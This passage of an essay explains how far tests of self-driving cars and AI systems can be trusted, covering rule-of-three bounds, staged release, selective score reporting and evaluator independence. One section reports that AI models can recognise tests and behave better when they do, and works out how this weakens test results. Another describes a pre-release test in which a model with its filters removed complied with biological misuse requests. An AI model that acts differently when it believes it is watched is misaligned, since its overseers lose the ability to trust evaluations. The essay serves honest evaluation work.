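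The rule of three can be used to estimate how long it would take to test a new version from scratch. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo uses, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it could cover that distance in a month. Driving 275 million miles without a death would take about a year and a half, and the company would have to leave the software unchanged all that time.

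### Models that recognise a test

Waymo's crash rates come from ordinary traffic, so its cars have no separate test to recognise. Chatbots and AI agents usually face artificial tests before release, and may behave differently in them than in real use. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, but not perfectly. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition.

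Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails those, but in real use and in the other tests it fails at rate p. The tester will see a failure rate of only (1 − r) × p. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound for real use is therefore:

p ≈ 3 / [(1 − r) × n]

If a model passes 3,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is 0.1%. If it recognises 90% of them, the bound rises to 1%. If it recognises all of them, the results put no bound on that rate, however many tests there are. Testers rarely know what share of the tests a model recognises, and it may recognise a test without writing that it has. They can make recognition harder by building tests from real requests, and check a sample of what the model does after release.

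### Using minor failures to predict grave ones

In reply to Kalra and Paddock, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since crashes are more common and driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most of them from becoming fatal. Reading from RAND's graph, Bishop estimated that about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate no worse than a human driver's. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that in a year at 10,000 miles each.

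In IIHS's data, about 1 in 184 of the human drivers' crashes was fatal. If the same share of Waymo's 64 crashes were fatal, the company could expect about 0.35 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.7 per 100 million, compared with 2.2 for human drivers. This estimated fatal crash rate is 68% lower only because Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, since the calculation assumes that a Waymo crash is as likely to kill someone as a human driver's crash.

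That assumption can be checked for serious injuries. In Waymo's figures for human drivers, about 5.7% of injury crashes caused a serious injury or death. At that rate, about 10 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have been that severe, but three were. The shortcut overestimated the number here, probably because Waymo avoided so many collisions at intersections and because many of its cars were empty.

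Estimating the rate of grave failures from minor ones can also be far too optimistic when the two have different causes. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Even a long record of scraped bumpers would have been little help in predicting what the software would do with a person under the car. Similarly, cars may enter closed freeway lanes without causing any damage until one hits a road crew. Testers can look for such failures directly, by counting how often cars turn into closed lanes or by staging rare emergencies on a track, but only for dangers they have already thought of.

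Simulation can provide some of the missing cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers already have, but it can't reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

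### Staged release, monitoring and expiry

A developer can also limit harm while there is still little evidence by releasing the system in stages. Suppose a system has completed 3,000 independent trials without a failure, so its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. At that rate, releasing it for 10,000 uses should cause no more than about 10 failures. If there are no failures in those uses either, the upper bound falls to about 0.023%, and the next stage could have 43,000 uses with the same limit of about 10 expected failures. Waymo takes a similar approach, with closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. The arithmetic applies only while conditions stay the same, so a move from city streets to freeways should start again with a small stage.

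Monitoring after release works well for common failures. At Waymo's recent pace and crash rate, the fleet has about 10 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 20. At the old rate, chance alone would produce that many in only about one month in 300. Serious-injury crashes happen about once every six months, so a doubling could go unnoticed for years.

IIHS considers the federal reporting system too weak to continuously monitor a large expansion. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read the crash descriptions by hand, and they call this unsustainable as fleets grow. They want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, and whether a person was supervising.

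The strictest policy would be for a system's validation to lapse with every new version. This would stop a developer from relying on a record that belongs to different software, but no version would ever last long enough to prove itself on deaths. Actuaries, who face the same problem when they set premiums for new drivers, use a compromise called credibility weighting:

Estimated rate = Z × (new version's rate) + (1 − Z) × (old versions' rate), where Z = m / (m + k)

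Here m is the new version's mileage, and k is the mileage at which the new and old records count equally. Suppose the old versions had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the new one has had 1.2 over its first 5 million. If k is 15 million, Z is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.80. For a correction to the passenger display, k could be very large. For a rewritten steering system, it should be close to zero, so that the old record counts for almost nothing. The choice of k depends on how much the update changed. The developer knows most about that, but also gains most from calling the change minor.

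## Can a test be believed without trusting the tester?

Anyone who reads Waymo's crash statistics has to take the company's word for how many miles its cars drove. People who defend trust in sources, as Hardwig did, can rightly make the same point about nearly every test of an AI system, since evidence usually reaches people as someone's word. Readers of METR's trial, for example, did not see the coin tosses. But tests differ greatly in how much readers have to take on trust and in how easily others would notice if the tester were wrong.

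### Results that anyone can check

A machine-checked proof requires very little trust, no matter who wrote it. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel could contain a bug, but others can check the same proof with a separately written kernel.

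The reader also has to trust that the right statement was proved. Suppose a company asks an AI to write a program that sorts lists of numbers and to prove that "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so its proof will pass. The company should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A customer can skip the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but has to read the statement and decide whether it means what the company claims.

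This method works only for claims that people can state exactly. Nobody can prove from axioms that a model detects sepsis. A proof also shows only that one answer is right, which is weak evidence of how often the system that produced it will be right in future.

Some answers are easy to check even without a formal proof. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) concerns a widely used US standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000. The standard includes a set of mathematical curves, each derived from a 20-byte number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to produce curves it could secretly break. The best available story was that an NSA employee had generated them from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

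The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the clock. If the generator starts from 14:50:08 UTC on 30 August 1997, the 2,688th seed it produces is the published seed for a curve called P-384. Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, describes writing a separate program to check this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Valsorda had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, and Anthropic's team won it and gave the prize to charity.

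The match can't be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even 10,000 tries for each second would produce fewer than a trillion of the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance of hitting a particular published seed by accident is less than 1 in 10³⁶. Readers who can't program still have to trust Valsorda, but the code is public, so any programmer could rerun it and report a discrepancy.

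Valsorda's program lets readers check the claim about the seeds with almost no trust, but they still have to take Anthropic's word that an internal Claude model worked out the answer in under half an hour. The seeds would match no matter who had found the method, so the check provides no evidence of how long Claude took or how much help it had from the ten Anthropic staff whom Valsorda credits.

The match alone doesn't rule out a secret weakness either. The generator produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda therefore estimated how many options the NSA could have had. Choosing any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 candidates would give about 2³⁰ options, or a billion. The most worrying technique cryptographers had proposed for planting a weak curve could have exploited 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times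 as many. That makes a deliberate weakness very implausible.

### Tests that others can repeat or watch

Few claims about AI performance are easy to check without trusting the tester. A tester can publish the questions so that others can repeat the test, but later models may then be trained on them. To avoid this, a third party often keeps the questions private, runs every system itself and publishes only the scores. Outsiders then have to trust the third party to write fair questions and keep them secret.

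FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows why the third party's independence matters. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the set and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version on a smaller set of problems and may have used more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that it cheated. But people who had relied on the announcement would have expected too much of the released version.

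Scores from an honest third party can still mislead if developers choose which ones to publish. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and that developers could withhold scores they didn't like. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's conclusions and said that any developer could test several versions. Even so, a developer that tests 27 versions gains more from luck than one that tests a single version. Operators can remove this advantage by scoring the chosen version only on new votes.

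Meta's announcement also advertised the score of a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and that the public couldn't download. That version ranked second, while the one Meta released ranked 32nd. New votes on the tuned version would not have corrected this, because the released version was a different system.

Testers can also be selective about their own results. If a trial measures 20 independent outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant (1 − 0.95²⁰). To prevent this, testers can register the main outcome, the sample size and the analysis before they collect any data. As with forecasts recorded in advance, anyone can then check whether the published result matches the registered plan.

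*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares large heart-disease trials published before and after 2000, when registration became standard. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 later ones. A drop this large would be expected if researchers had often chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, though other things also changed in those years.

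Two sides that disagree can design a test together, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. Before anyone sees the data, they agree on the cases, the measure and the results that would count against each of them. Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute had no such agreement about superforecasters, so Good Judgment could object to the size of the teams and the choice of questions after AI had nearly caught up. A joint test is easier for outsiders to believe because each side has a reason to look for flaws that favour the other, though neither is likely to notice a mistaken assumption they share.

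### Evidence before advertising

Most buyers see an advertisement rather than a test. In the United States, advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out this rule in a 1972 case involving the drug company Pfizer. A company that advertises without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if its claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence it needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises that "tests prove" its claim must have tests that prove it.

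The rule covers only claims that someone could test. A company that calls its chatbot "the smartest assistant ever" takes less legal risk than one that advertises 98% accuracy, although the precise claim is far more useful to a buyer.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado concerned the company's claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. Customers could have checked this themselves by trying the detector on 20 general texts of known authorship. A detector that accurate would get at least 18 right about 99% of the time, while one with the 53% accuracy cited in the FTC's complaint would do so about once in 2,000 attempts.

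Few hospitals could check a sepsis model this cheaply, so a company's duty to hold evidence matters more for such models. But companies don't usually have to publish that evidence, so buyers are trusting the regulator to ask for it. A regulator can investigate only a small share of companies' claims.

### Outside evaluators in 2026

By late 2026 some developers were giving outside evaluators access to models before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's model could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI also gave SecureBio versions with some or all of the biological safeguards removed, which ordinary users can't get.

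That access revealed a problem that testing only the finished product would have missed. The released product has separate filters that screen requests, and the model itself should also refuse dangerous ones. In SecureBio's test on evading biological screening, versions with all their safeguards refused requests throughout, but an early version with the filters switched off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. However, a developer that knows which test its model failed can train the model for that test, so new requests of the same kind would provide better evidence that the problem is fixed.

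Evaluators who depend on a developer's invitation have a reason not to offend the developer. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those working under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. AI evaluators face a similar conflict of interest, though they may care more about their reputations than the factories' auditors did.

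*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) proposes independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems, with public money for shared test data and computing. The Gujarat experiment suggests that these bodies should also keep developers from choosing their own evaluator.

### When expert opinion is the only yardstick

Even an independent evaluator needs something to compare the AI's answers with. If an AI rates one research proposal above another, there may be no outcome to check, because nobody will carry out both projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this problem by measuring how often AI models and experienced researchers preferred the same AI safety research proposals.

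Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

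The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. None of the others did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, there would have been nearly a 40% chance that at least one would score significantly above 50%. Fable 5 probably wasn't just lucky, though, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time.

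Some of the disagreement arose because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered their AI safety questions, although the models and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

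The comparison with people was also uneven. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments but the models couldn't. One of the paper's authors replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test is therefore good evidence that models in 2026 didn't reliably share these researchers' quick judgments, but weaker evidence that they were bad at choosing research.

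### Judging a system that exceeds its judges

A test based on agreement becomes harder to interpret as the AI improves. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% implies that q is about 0.87. A perfect model would therefore match the researchers' choices only 87% of the time, because it would disagree with them whenever they were wrong. A score above 87% would suggest that the model had learned to copy their mistakes.

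Mistakes the judges share are worse. If all the researchers overrate a fashionable topic and so choose wrongly on 20 of 100 pairs, a model that copies them scores 100 and a perfect one scores 80. A developer choosing between them by score would pick the worse model. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that developers could in this way build very powerful tools that steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing.

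People might be able to judge an expert system's arguments even when they couldn't have found the answer themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation bias* (2025) with 192 people and a 2023 version of GPT-4. The questions were hard, and the model got 75% of them right. Someone who accepted every answer would also be right 75% of the time, so questioning the model helps only if people reject more wrong answers than right ones.

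People who read arguments for both answers before questioning the model were more accurate when the model was wrong, but no more accurate overall. In a second study, people looked up the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The methods were simple and the participants weren't experts, so better-designed methods might work. But Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that people had probably helped because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models gain knowledge.

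AI systems could do the judging instead, but someone would have to test them too. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models to tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised all the proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A newer model may do better, but a judge whose verdicts depend this much on the prompt would need its own validation.

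Researchers can avoid relying on opinion if they can find an outcome to measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the human researchers' papers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

A model with better ideas than the whole field would also do badly on that measure. The researchers therefore had experts review proposals without knowing which came from AI. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests they were weak rather than ahead of their time. But this check again relies on expert opinion, and experts might not recognise an idea far ahead of their field.

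### Verification by political opponents

Political questions add another difficulty, because people may distrust any expert who disagrees with them. In the Forethought essay that proposed past-casting, Finnveden wants as many people as possible to have a technically skilled institution they trust to verify claims about an AI. Institutions with different political affiliations could all examine the same system, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the AIs' answers converge.

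Institutions with opposing views are useful because they are unlikely to overlook the same bias. Suppose any competent evaluator would approve a fair system 90% of the time, while a left-leaning evaluator would approve a left-biased system 80% of the time and a right-leaning evaluator would approve it 10% of the time. Assuming the evaluators work independently, the table shows how confident someone should be that the system is fair after two approvals, if they started out 50% confident.

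| Who approves the system | Probability if it is fair | Probability if it is biased | Belief that it is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two left-leaning evaluators | 0.81 | 0.64 | 56% |
| One left-leaning and one right-leaning | 0.81 | 0.08 | 91% |

Evaluators might also reject a fair system because it gave answers their side disliked. Finnveden points out that people may be more willing to support a new method of finding the truth before they know what it will conclude, since most expect it to agree with them. The institutions should therefore settle the test and the pass mark before they see any of the system's answers on disputed questions.

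Political opposition gives little protection against errors unrelated to politics. If both institutions train their AIs on mostly the same web pages, the two systems may repeat the same falsehood, and neither institution would have a reason to look for it.
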